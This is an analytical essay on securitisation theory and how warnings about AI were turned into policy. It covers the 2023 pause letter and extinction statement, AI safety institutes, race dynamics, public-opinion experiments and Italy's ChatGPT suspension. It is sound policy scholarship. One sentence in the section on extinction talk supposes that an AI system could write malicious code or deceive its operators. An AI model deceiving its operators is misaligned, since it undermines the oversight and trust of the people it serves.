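# Securitisation of AI: how calling AI a threat leads to moratoria, restrictions and exceptional powers

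## What securitisation means and how to recognise it

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a grave threat that justifies measures outside normal political procedure. The term comes from the study of international relations, where scholars use it to explain why governments treat some dangers as emergencies and others as routine. (The older banking term is unrelated and means bundling loans into tradable securities.) Terrorism is a common example. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short introduction to the theory, notes that many more people die each year in traffic accidents than in terrorist attacks. Yet since September 2001 governments have responded to terrorism with wars, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights, while they have responded to road deaths with speed limits and vehicle standards.

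Politicians, scientists and company heads now describe AI as a threat, some to humanity, others to national security or social stability. Distinguishing securitisation from ordinary regulation takes some care, because a government can restrict a technology harshly without declaring an emergency and can use emergency powers for minor measures.

### Security as a speech act

Securitisation theory began in Copenhagen at the end of the Cold War, when many scholars wanted to widen the idea of security beyond armies to include poverty, migration and the environment. According to Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, Ole Wæver, a researcher at the city's Conflict and Peace Research Institute, objected that if security meant everything worth protecting, it would cover the whole political agenda, and that nobody had explained how an issue came to be labelled a security issue.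 In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver rejected two assumptions that he thought both sides of the debate shared: that security is a fact that exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better.

Wæver replaced the first assumption with an idea from the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin had pointed out that some sentences perform an action instead of describing something. A person who says "I promise" has thereby promised, and people can place bets and name ships in the same way. Austin's followers call such utterances speech acts. In Wæver's view, calling something a security problem is also a speech act. When representatives of the state say this about a development, they move it into a separate category and claim "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it".

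Wæver took the logic of that claim from war. A state that loses its sovereignty can no longer decide anything else, so defence comes before every other question and arguments about cost have to wait. Leaders can apply the same reasoning to subjects that have nothing to do with armies. Wæver wrote that an issue becomes a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", which means that people in power can use the label whenever they want control of a subject. His slogan was therefore "less security, more politics", by which he meant that people should argue about most problems in the ordinary way and keep the emergency label for very few.

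The speech act can also fail, and Wæver's main example is the collapse of the communist regimes of Central and Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades, their leaders had blocked unwanted change by presenting it as a threat to the system's survival. These claims had to be backed by police, a loyal inner circle and, in the extreme case, tanks from allied neighbours. By 1989 the inner circle had stopped believing, and nobody was willing to take the central role and issue the call to order, so invoking security no longer worked. A leader who invokes security therefore takes a risk, because if nobody responds, the failure shows how little authority the leader has left.

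In *Security*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) turned these ideas into a framework with named parts, which is usually called the Copenhagen School. The *securitising actor* is the person or body that declares the threat. The *referent object* is what the actor says is in danger, such as a state, a national identity, an economy or a species, and it must have some accepted claim to survive. If the referent object is larger than a state, usually humanity as a whole, scholars speak of *macrosecuritisation*. The *audience* is the people whose acceptance the actor needs. When a minister tells parliament that the nation will not survive unless it grants new powers this week, the minister is the actor, the nation is the referent object and parliament is the audience.

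The same book places every issue on a scale with three positions. An issue is non-politicised while the state does not deal with it. It becomes politicised once it is a matter of public policy, on which governments make decisions and spend money under the usual rules and amid open disagreement. It is securitised once governments no longer handle it under those rules. Issues move in both directions, and the book calls the return from emergency treatment to ordinary bargaining *desecuritisation*.

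A speech that presents something as an existential threat is only a *securitising move*. Critical Legal Thinking explains that securitisation follows if the audience accepts both the threat and the need for extraordinary measures. Many moves fail. Climate change is an example on Oels's (2012) reading of the Copenhagen position: politicians and campaigners have used the language of security about it for years, but there is no evidence that governments responded with undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures. By the same standard, an open letter warning that AI could end civilisation is only a move, even if its signatories are famous.

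To call a danger securitised is to describe how people handle it, and the danger itself may be imaginary, exaggerated or real. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) refuses to "peek behind this to decide whether it is really a threat", in a passage quoted in Floyd's *Security and the Environment*, which revises the theory. *Securitization Theory* (Balzacq, 2011) argues that the Copenhagen School takes this indifference too far. A typhoon wrecks a town whatever anyone says about it, and events like that affect whether people listen to a warning.

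Balzacq's historical example shows how much the setting matters, even when the threat is invented. In 1678 a perjurer named Titus Oates persuaded much of Protestant England that Catholics were plotting to murder King Charles II and seize the country. The courts executed seven men for treason, largely on made-up evidence, and Parliament passed an act that barred Catholics from both its houses. Oates told the story well, but Balzacq argues that it worked because of what had come before. Many Londoners blamed Catholics for the fire of 1666, the heir to the throne was a Catholic, and the Catholic king of France had just invaded the Netherlands.

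### How to tell whether an audience has accepted

The original theory is weakest in its account of the audience. Its founders require only that the threat "gain enough resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and they do not say how to measure resonance. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) reviews attempts to fix this. One proposal is to treat a change of policy as the sign that the audience has accepted the claim, but policies change by degrees, so it is still unclear how much change counts as acceptance. Another is to study each audience separately, since a claim that persuades voters may not persuade scientists or civil servants.

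Audiences can disagree, as they did over the Iraq war. In 2003 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament, and the invasion went ahead. The scholar Paul Roe, whose analysis the three reviewers cite, calls the public's backing moral support and Parliament's backing formal support. This distinction leads to the idea of the enabling audience, the one whose consent lets the actor act. For a statute, that is the legislature, but for an order that a president can sign alone, there may be no enabling audience in advance and only a court afterwards.

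Floyd would drop the requirement that an audience accept the threat claim. She holds that a securitisation exists when the relevant agent changes its behaviour and justifies the change by the threat it has declared. This is much easier to observe than acceptance, and it suits orders from the executive, which audiences often accept late or never. But Floyd also drops the requirement that anybody break a rule, so a ministry that hires ten inspectors and cites a threat would qualify. Her test is a good way to find out whether a threat claim had consequences, but it is little help in judging whether officials left ordinary politics to bring them about.

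### Security made through routine

Other scholars think the dramatic speech has had too much attention. Didier Bigo, a sociologist of policing and borders, is the leading figure in this group, which some call the Paris School. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010), which Bigo co-wrote, argues that officials make security mostly in their daily work, with databases, profiles, patrols and joint committees. Police, customs, border and intelligence services compete for budgets and standing, and they draw authority from what they claim to know about danger. Bigo observes that these professionals have grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking under one heading. Methods designed for one problem then spread to the others without anyone needing to announce an emergency.

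On this view a policy tool is never purely technical, because its designers build their idea of the danger into it. The European Union's databases on people who enter and move around its territory, for example, sort those people into categories and favour one style of policing, which is to trace whoever has been marked. Balzacq adds that some security problems arise from practices that were not intended to create them.

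The French waiting zones show what the speech-centred account can miss. France holds refugees and unwanted migrants who arrive at its airports, ports and stations in areas called *zones d'attente*. A person there is on French soil but has not legally entered France, and so has weaker safeguards against detention, less access to a judge and fewer rights of appeal. Even someone taken from the zone to hospital is still legally outside the country. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka stress that all of this rests on ordinary law, with no emergency decree or suspension of the constitution. They conclude that exceptional measures cannot be the test of whether securitisation has taken place.

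The two accounts require different evidence. Researchers who follow the Copenhagen School look for the text of the speech, signs that a particular audience accepted it (a vote, a poll, a court that deferred to the government), and the rule that officials then set aside. Those who follow Bigo and Balzacq look at staff lists, budgets, application forms, database fields, and which agency chairs the meeting. Suppose a government moves the testing of AI models from a standards office to an intelligence service by internal memo. Copenhagen School researchers would find little because there is no public speech to examine, while those who follow Bigo and Balzacq would count the transfer itself as evidence. If instead a president calls AI a mortal danger at a rally and no office changes what it does, Copenhagen School researchers would record a failed attempt at securitisation, and those who follow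 Bigo and Balzacq would find almost no evidence of it.

The practice account also has a weakness. If any form or database can count as securitisation, it is hard to say what doesn't, which is close to the endless widening that Wæver complained about in 1995. Balzacq treats the two accounts as ideal types and expects most real studies to mix them. Mixing them seems right for AI policy, because speeches and votes are better evidence of whether anyone accepted a threat and which rule was set aside, but who ended up with the power is clearer from administrative records.

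### Threat framing and risk framing

Officials can also treat something as a danger without calling it an emergency. Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), on the politics of climate change, describes this as a separate logic called "riskification", in which officials try to control the conditions that might one day produce harm. Some earlier writers had claimed that talk of risk was just a broader form of securitisation, with exceptional measures made permanent and aimed at hypothetical dangers.

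*Threat framing* presents an issue as a danger that urgent action must stop, while *risk framing* presents it as a probability that standing rules should manage. Threat framing usually includes an adversary and a deadline. The table follows a scheme by Mark Rhinard and colleagues, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) adapted it in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*.

| | Threat framing | Risk framing | Ordinary politics |
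|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | An issue that government can measure and adjust |
| What the speaker asks for | Defence against an outside danger | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs |

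The same hazard can be framed as a threat or as a risk. If an AI model might help somebody make a dangerous pathogen, a speaker who frames this as a threat names the terrorist or hostile state that would use the model and demands that the government stop its release now. A speaker who frames it as a risk asks how likely misuse is and proposes tests before every release, a duty to report incidents and some margin for error.

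Risk framing is usually gentler than threat framing in procedure, but it also has costs. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that threat framing feeds a constant story of crisis and diverts resources from other priorities, but also that risk framing can spread a vague, lasting sense of insecurity through public and private life. A rule for managing risk may also have no end date, whereas an emergency is supposed to end.

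### Two ways of talking about AI in the United States

In an article in a Colombian social science journal, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied which of these framings influential Americans apply to AI. They collected 25 "speech acts", a term they use for whole documents as well as statements, from US government bodies, from scientific and technical organisations and individual experts, and from the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). Each speech act had to come through an established channel and from somebody with the standing to shape public debate. The researchers then tagged passages with 30 codes in Atlas.ti, a text-analysis program, counted how often each code appeared and recorded which codes appeared together.

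"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135, "threat" with 383 and "adversary" with 255. "Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once, while "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times. The codes seem to form two vocabularies, which the authors call grammars, one about rules and risks and the other about enemies and armed force.

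Among government texts, the grammar depended on the institution. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 leaned heavily towards risk, with "regulation" making up 20.32% of all codes and "militarization" 1.60%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the balance was reversed, with 3.34% for "regulation" and 10.67% for "militarization". That report also mentioned China 696 times. In a 2020 Congressional Research Service paper on AI and national security, "militarization" reached 43.7%. Two of the 25 texts fitted neither grammar. One of them, a State Department text of September 2024 on AI and sustainable development, was coded as having no enemy, no military language and nothing in need of protection.

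Scientists and technical organisations mostly spoke of humanity as a whole, but their framing varied. The joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, warned of catastrophe but asked for international governance. The paper classes this as risk framing. It classes a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, as threat framing because the statement placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

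The findings are plausible but tentative, because the corpus is only twenty-five texts, which the researchers chose themselves. The percentages also partly reflect the type of document. An executive order tells agencies what to do, so it will contain more regulatory language than a report by a commission on national security. The paper also suggests that threat language belonged more to the first Trump administration and risk language to Biden's, but it calls the evidence inconclusive because a 2020 Trump order on trustworthy AI in government leaned towards risk. Both researchers work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the research, and they recommend the risk approach.

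A bigger limit is that the study only catalogues what the Copenhagen School calls securitising moves. It doesn't test whether any audience accepted a claim or whether any policy changed because of one.

The paper argues that many proposed rules for AI need no securitisation. Biden's order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, and regulators ask for comparable things in aviation and pharmaceuticals. The paper adds that government would probably need securitisation before it could register, monitor and control every AI above some level of capability. That second claim is doubtful, because medicines regulators already decide which drugs may go on sale under ordinary statutes, with published criteria and a right of appeal. A demanding rule may be harder to pass without a sense of emergency, but its severity does not put it outside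 normal procedure.

### Strict measures and exceptional measures

Public argument about AI often confuses how strict a measure is with how exceptional the procedure behind it was. Strictness depends on how much the measure forbids, to whom and for how long. An *exceptional measure* skips or shortens the usual procedure, and its makers justify it by pointing to a threat. *Ordinary politics* means deciding through the usual debate, legislation or rulemaking, with stated reasons and review.

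Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a legislature bans the training of all AI models above a certain size for five years. The sponsors publish the bill eighteen months before the vote. Committees hear companies, scientists and unions, and members amend the text twice. The final law states its reasons, allows challenges in court and lapses unless the legislature renews it. The ban is a *moratorium*, a halt to an activity for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. It is about as strict as a law can be for the firms concerned, but it is not exceptional, because its opponents had their say and can campaign for repeal.

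In the second case, a ministry issues an order at eleven at night that takes effect at midnight. Anyone who releases an AI model must first send the ministry a one-page notice with the model's name and a contact address. The ministry cites national security, gives no further reasons, consults nobody and provides no appeal. The order is exceptional even though complying takes only an afternoon, because the ministry has claimed the power to bind an entire industry overnight on its own authority. If nobody objects, the ministry can use the same power to demand much more in its next order.

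A study should record both the burden a measure imposes and the procedure used to adopt it, because the ban is the more alarming case by burden and the order is by procedure. A severe measure can also rest on ordinary law, as the French waiting zones do. The act against English Catholics was severe too, and Parliament passed it in a panic over a plot that did not exist, so a false threat can produce a harsh law by the regular route. The panic alone does not show whether the act was also exceptional, which depends on whether Parliament cut short its usual steps.

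The line between ordinary and exceptional measures is not always sharp. Many legislatures have passed laws in advance that let a minister or regulator act quickly in a crisis, and an official who uses such a power is following a legal procedure while skipping the ordinary one. It is better to ask how far a measure departs from the normal route, including whether officials gave notice and reasons, whether the people affected could respond, and whether a court could intervene. The normal route also differs between countries. Most research on securitisation concerns democracies, as Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out. In a one-party state, the usual procedure may include very little open debate, so a measure there should be compared with how that state normally makes rules of the same kind.

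### Five questions for any case

Five questions bring the two accounts of securitisation together and keep the severity of a measure apart from the way officials adopted it.

1. **Who declared the threat, and to what?** The answer names the securitising actor and the referent object. The wording shows whether the actor used threat framing or risk framing, and if nobody made a public declaration, the agency that designed the tool takes the actor's place.
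2. **Who had to accept it?** This means the enabling audience first of all: the legislature, court, regulator or official without whose consent the measure would have stopped. Public opinion matters too, but it can point the other way, as it did for Blair.
3. **Which normal procedure did officials set aside?** A useful answer names a step, such as a consultation period, a committee stage, a statement of reasons or a hearing. If officials skipped no step, the measure may still be very strict, but it belongs to ordinary politics.
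4. **Who gained authority?** Budgets, staff and new legal powers are better evidence here than speeches. The winner may be a body that never spoke in public about the threat.
5. **How does the measure end?** It may carry an expiry date or a condition for lifting it, or it may last until a court or a later government steps in. Where there is no such route, the issue has no clear way back to ordinary politics, even after the alarm has passed.

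## The 2023 calls for a pause and the institutions that followed

In the spring of 2023, two short public texts brought the danger of advanced AI, previously a specialists' worry, to heads of government. "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a halt to the most ambitious work, while the "Statement on AI Risk" asked only that the risk be treated as a global priority. Governments took up the issue and set up new institutions, but none ordered a halt.

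### A letter with demands and a statement without any

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The letter called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said the pause must be public and verifiable and include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

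The letter also proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, with independent auditors checking that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI work could continue. Developers would meanwhile help governments build lasting institutions and policies, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. The letter cited human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, as proof that societies can stop a dangerous technology.

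The letter presented "society and humanity" as the referent object, the thing under threat, and listed dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace people. It used threat framing when it described an "out-of-control race" and demanded an immediate stop, and risk framing when it proposed auditors and liability rules. The proposed moratorium was strict, but nothing in the text made it exceptional. The letter did not specify which government should impose it or under what law, so a parliament could have debated and passed it as a statute, or a president could have tried to decree it.

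More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when it became public, according to Fortune (2023), and the institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Elon Musk. The heads of two smaller AI companies and a few DeepMind researchers also signed, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. In answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that somebody had maliciously added false names after the text leaked early, and that not every signatory agreed with all of it.

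Those three chief executives did sign the second text, which the Center for AI Safety published at the end of May. So did Bengio, his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of other researchers and industry leaders. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement's only referent object is humanity, which makes it a very pure attempt at macrosecuritisation. Unlike most threat framing, it names no adversary, sets no deadline and proposes no specific action. This is probably why the heads of the leading laboratories could sign it, since calling extinction risk a priority did not commit them to anything, whereas a pause would have stopped their next models.

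### Official warnings and bodies without powers

Officials soon took up the language of the statement. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) cites press reports that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had adopted the companies' message about existential threats after meeting their heads. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, took the message to the UN General Assembly in September 2023. The same month, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026, *AI going rogue?*). These leaders accepted the threat but not the need for emergency measures.

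In July 2023 seven American firms, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, let outside experts probe them and share information about dangers. On 1 and 2 November the British government hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to cooperate on research. Two days before the summit, 122 non-governmental organisations wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to complain that industry dominated the debate.

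Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week. The British one grew out of a £100 million government taskforce and sat inside the science ministry. The American one belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate. Both employed people to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Other countries founded similar bodies, and in 2024 the institutes formed an international network.

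| Body or instrument | Basis | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Company promises | Nothing |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Reports on the training and testing of the largest models |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Political agreement between states | Nothing |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Decision by ministers, without a statute | Nothing; it tested models by agreement with developers |
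| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Part of NIST | Nothing; it tested models by agreement with developers |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Company promises | Nothing |

The reporting duty for AI developers was the only binding measure, and its procedure was also the closest to exceptional. President Biden imposed it by executive order under a Korean War law for steering industrial production towards national defence, so Congress did not have to vote on it. The burden was light, since companies had to send information but could carry on training. The duty was also easy to remove, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

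The commitments made at a second summit, in Seoul, came closest to the letter's demand for a pause. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. In principle this is a conditional moratorium, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, with a new team working alongside the interior ministry. It would no longer cover bias or freedom of speech. In June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included examining the AI systems of foreign adversaries and resisting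 what Lutnick called burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments.

Neither body gained the power to demand a model or block a release. But the referent object changed from humanity in 2023 to national security in 2025, and in the American case also to the country's lead in the technology. Scholars who follow Bigo would pay more attention to these changes in partners and tasks than to the summit speeches. The changes brought AI testing closer to the work of police and security agencies without any minister having to declare an emergency.

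### Why no pause came

One explanation is that nobody had the authority to order a pause. This was largely true in Britain and the United States in March 2023, when no regulator there licensed the training of AI models. Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, already had power over the handling of personal data and used it to restrict ChatGPT within days of the letter, though on different grounds. But a lack of authority explains only the first months, because governments then designed new bodies and chose not to give them this power, and legislatures could have passed a moratorium at any time.

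Experts were also divided. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the probability of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. Opinion was still divided when *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists to pick the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities drew 21.6%.

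Disagreement about the danger can't fully explain why no pause followed, because people who accepted the danger were still divided over a pause. The heads of the three leading laboratories endorsed the warning about extinction, and their laboratories went on training larger models. Musk signed the letter calling for a pause, then announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

Rivalry explains this behaviour better. A company that stops alone loses ground to the others, which is why the letter called for every key actor to take part. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of online participants raced to develop a technology. In each round, they chose between safe and unsafe development and could see each other's progress. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Falling behind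 pushed players towards the unsafe choice. Online participants are a poor stand-in for company boards, but the finding is consistent with what the laboratories did.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT's release, members of the Biden administration came to think that AI with general human-level abilities might arrive soon and suddenly and give whoever had it first a lasting advantage. Officials in Washington concluded that the United States had to get there before China, while the signatories of the letter, who had a similar picture of the future, concluded that everyone should stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding such a race, and that China, at least in public, does not obviously act as if it is in one.

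*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states as self-interested and finds that a moratorium becomes a state's best choice once the harm from losing control of AI is large enough compared with the other stakes. On that reasoning, governments in 2023 either thought the harm too small or doubted that others would stop. The paper argues that the perceived harm is growing and cites the two 2023 texts, official actions and opinion polls. But letters and polls are weak evidence of what governments believe, and governments' actions in 2023 suggest that they wanted to watch the technology without slowing it. A week after the date of the letter, the British government published a policy paper that promised a "pro-innovation approach" and proposed no new regulator.

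At first, nobody had the authority to order a pause, and commercial and strategic rivalry gave those who could have created that authority reasons not to. Campaigners returned to the idea in 2025 with a statement against superintelligence, and legislators followed with bills in 2026.

### The case against extinction talk

Some scholars think the warnings did harm even without a pause. Westerstrand and colleagues examine the claim that AI can, and perhaps inevitably will, surpass human intelligence, and could wipe out humanity if nobody controls it. They apply three tests from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas: whether a claim is true, whether the speaker means it, and whether it respects accepted norms. Habermas calls a speech act that fails any of these tests "strategic", meaning it influences people by something other than the better argument. Westerstrand and colleagues find problems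 with all three, and fear that the claim will turn AI development into a game that serves the economic interests of a few.

Their argument about truth is the least convincing. They hold that intelligence and consciousness cannot be reduced to the matter of the brain, so engineers will not produce them by copying how the brain works. But an AI system could write malicious code or deceive its operators whether it meets a philosopher's definition of intelligence or not. Their point about who controls the conversation is stronger. People who decide what a debate is about also influence which rules seem necessary. Time and money spent on hypothetical machines also may not be available for existing problems such as discrimination and mass surveillance.

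Bareis and colleagues reviewed the academic literature behind the warnings. Their database search in September 2024 returned 233 results, from which they kept 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with humans or by supposing that it would become conscious. Few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues also argue that apocalyptic stories imply that the time to act is running out, which makes paying attention to anything else look irresponsible. This resembles Wæver's complaint that security talk pushes other questions aside.

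The review is good evidence that much of this literature is speculative, but it leaves out most of the debate. It notes that blogs, books and commentaries dominate discussion of the subject, and it excludes them to hold the arguments to an academic standard. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the best arguments in those sources are sound.

The charge that extinction talk favours companies fits the statement of May 2023, which gave company heads a hearing with prime ministers without requiring anything of the companies, but it does not fit the Californian bill SB 1047, one of the main examples that Bareis and colleagues give. The Center for AI Safety helped to draft the bill, which would have imposed safety tests and legal liability on the largest developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Bareis and colleagues also say that Vice President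 JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. That claim is hard to reconcile with Vance's statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity and not about safety.

*Big bang, low bar* replies to a similar criticism from the editors of *Nature*, who had urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was causing harm in the present. It argues that when the possible harm is enormous, a fairly small chance of it is enough to justify a serious discussion. This is a good reason to keep the subject open, but it does not show which measures would be justified. People who accept a low bar for discussing a danger can still ask for much more evidence before anyone receives emergency powers.

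### How the public responds to threat language

Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this claim in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, then 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential danger. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the results.

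The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. There was no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, their readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, readers rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

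This is solid evidence about what individuals worry about after reading a few headlines. But the critics mainly fear that ministers and funders will neglect present harms, and no survey of the public can settle whether they will. A minister's time is limited in a way that a reader's capacity for worry may not be.

Warnings of extinction are also bad at moving people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last of six themes. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The team works for advocacy and campaigning organisations and wanted to find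 messages that mobilise people, but this forced choice leaves little room to steer the answers. The team also reports that web searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the letter, the statement and the Bletchley summit. They rose only in August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

A real event can make warnings of catastrophic AI risk easier to believe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups on this risk. In the first, participants heard about warnings from Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and regarded the danger as conjecture. Before the second, the full extent of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, became public, and the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of it. Most participants had not heard of the incident, but they now took the future dangers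 seriously, and many were horrified. Focus groups are small and participants were not randomly assigned to the two rounds, so the size of the effect is unknown. The result is consistent with Balzacq's argument that events affect whether an audience listens.

Narrower threats can also increase support for rules. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports an experiment with 993 people, 482 of whom read that unrestricted AI tools could erode children's quantitative reasoning skills. Their beliefs about the tools' long-run effect on those skills moved by 0.43 standard deviations, from positive to negative. Their demand for the tools hardly changed, but their support for collective restrictions rose. People may want a rule that binds everyone but be unwilling to give up an advantage alone, and the laboratories faced the same problem in 2023. In an experiment with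 2,142 participants, described in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found more support for regulation among Americans who read about AI's environmental costs.

Polls suggest that public opposition did not prevent a pause. About 60% of respondents in a 2023 YouGov poll backed the six-month proposal, and 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the exact words of the extinction statement that July. The statement was easy to agree with because it called for no specific action, however, and agreement varied between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares that 70% with about 40% among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, 64% of American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers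 had proved it safe.

Voters prefer something less drastic when they are given a wider choice. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, respondents chose mandatory safety standards over both a ban and no regulation. The group asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, the kind of work that the British and American institutes had moved towards in 2025.

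## Europe: Italy's emergency suspensions and the EU's risk-based law

On 30 March 2023, eight days after the date of the open letter calling for a pause, Italy's data protection authority (the Garante) ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked its Italian users. The Garante was enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, rather than acting on fears of human extinction. It used the same law against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. The EU as a whole moved more slowly, spending over three years on the AI Act, a statute that sorts uses of AI by risk.

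### How Italy suspended ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante read about the bug in the press and opened an investigation on its own initiative, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days after the bug, its president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone. A panel of four normally makes the Garante's decisions, but the authority's internal rules let the president act for the panel in urgent cases.

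The Garante explained its four objections in an English statement, Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*. OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data. It seemed to have no legal basis for using that data in bulk to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and nothing stopped children from using it and receiving unsuitable answers. Under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, a data protection authority can limit or ban data processing, temporarily or permanently. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the limitation took effect as soon as OpenAI received the order, and the company had 20 days to report what it had done to comply.

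The lawyer Carlo Blengino objected to the procedure three days later, in a mailing-list message that Benedetto (2023) quotes. He wrote that the president had acted alone because the matter was supposedly too urgent to wait for the panel, but that the order did not explain the urgency. The criticism is fair, because ChatGPT had been public for four months and most of the Garante's complaints concerned how OpenAI had built and run it from the start.

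OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, its managers spoke to the panel by video on 5 April, and the panel ratified the president's order on 8 April. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April to get the ban lifted. These included explaining how it used people's data for training, letting people in Italy object to this, correcting or erasing false information about them, and asking users their age. OpenAI had longer to meet the other two conditions, which were a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. The order also gave OpenAI, as a company based abroad, 60 days to appeal to an ordinary court.

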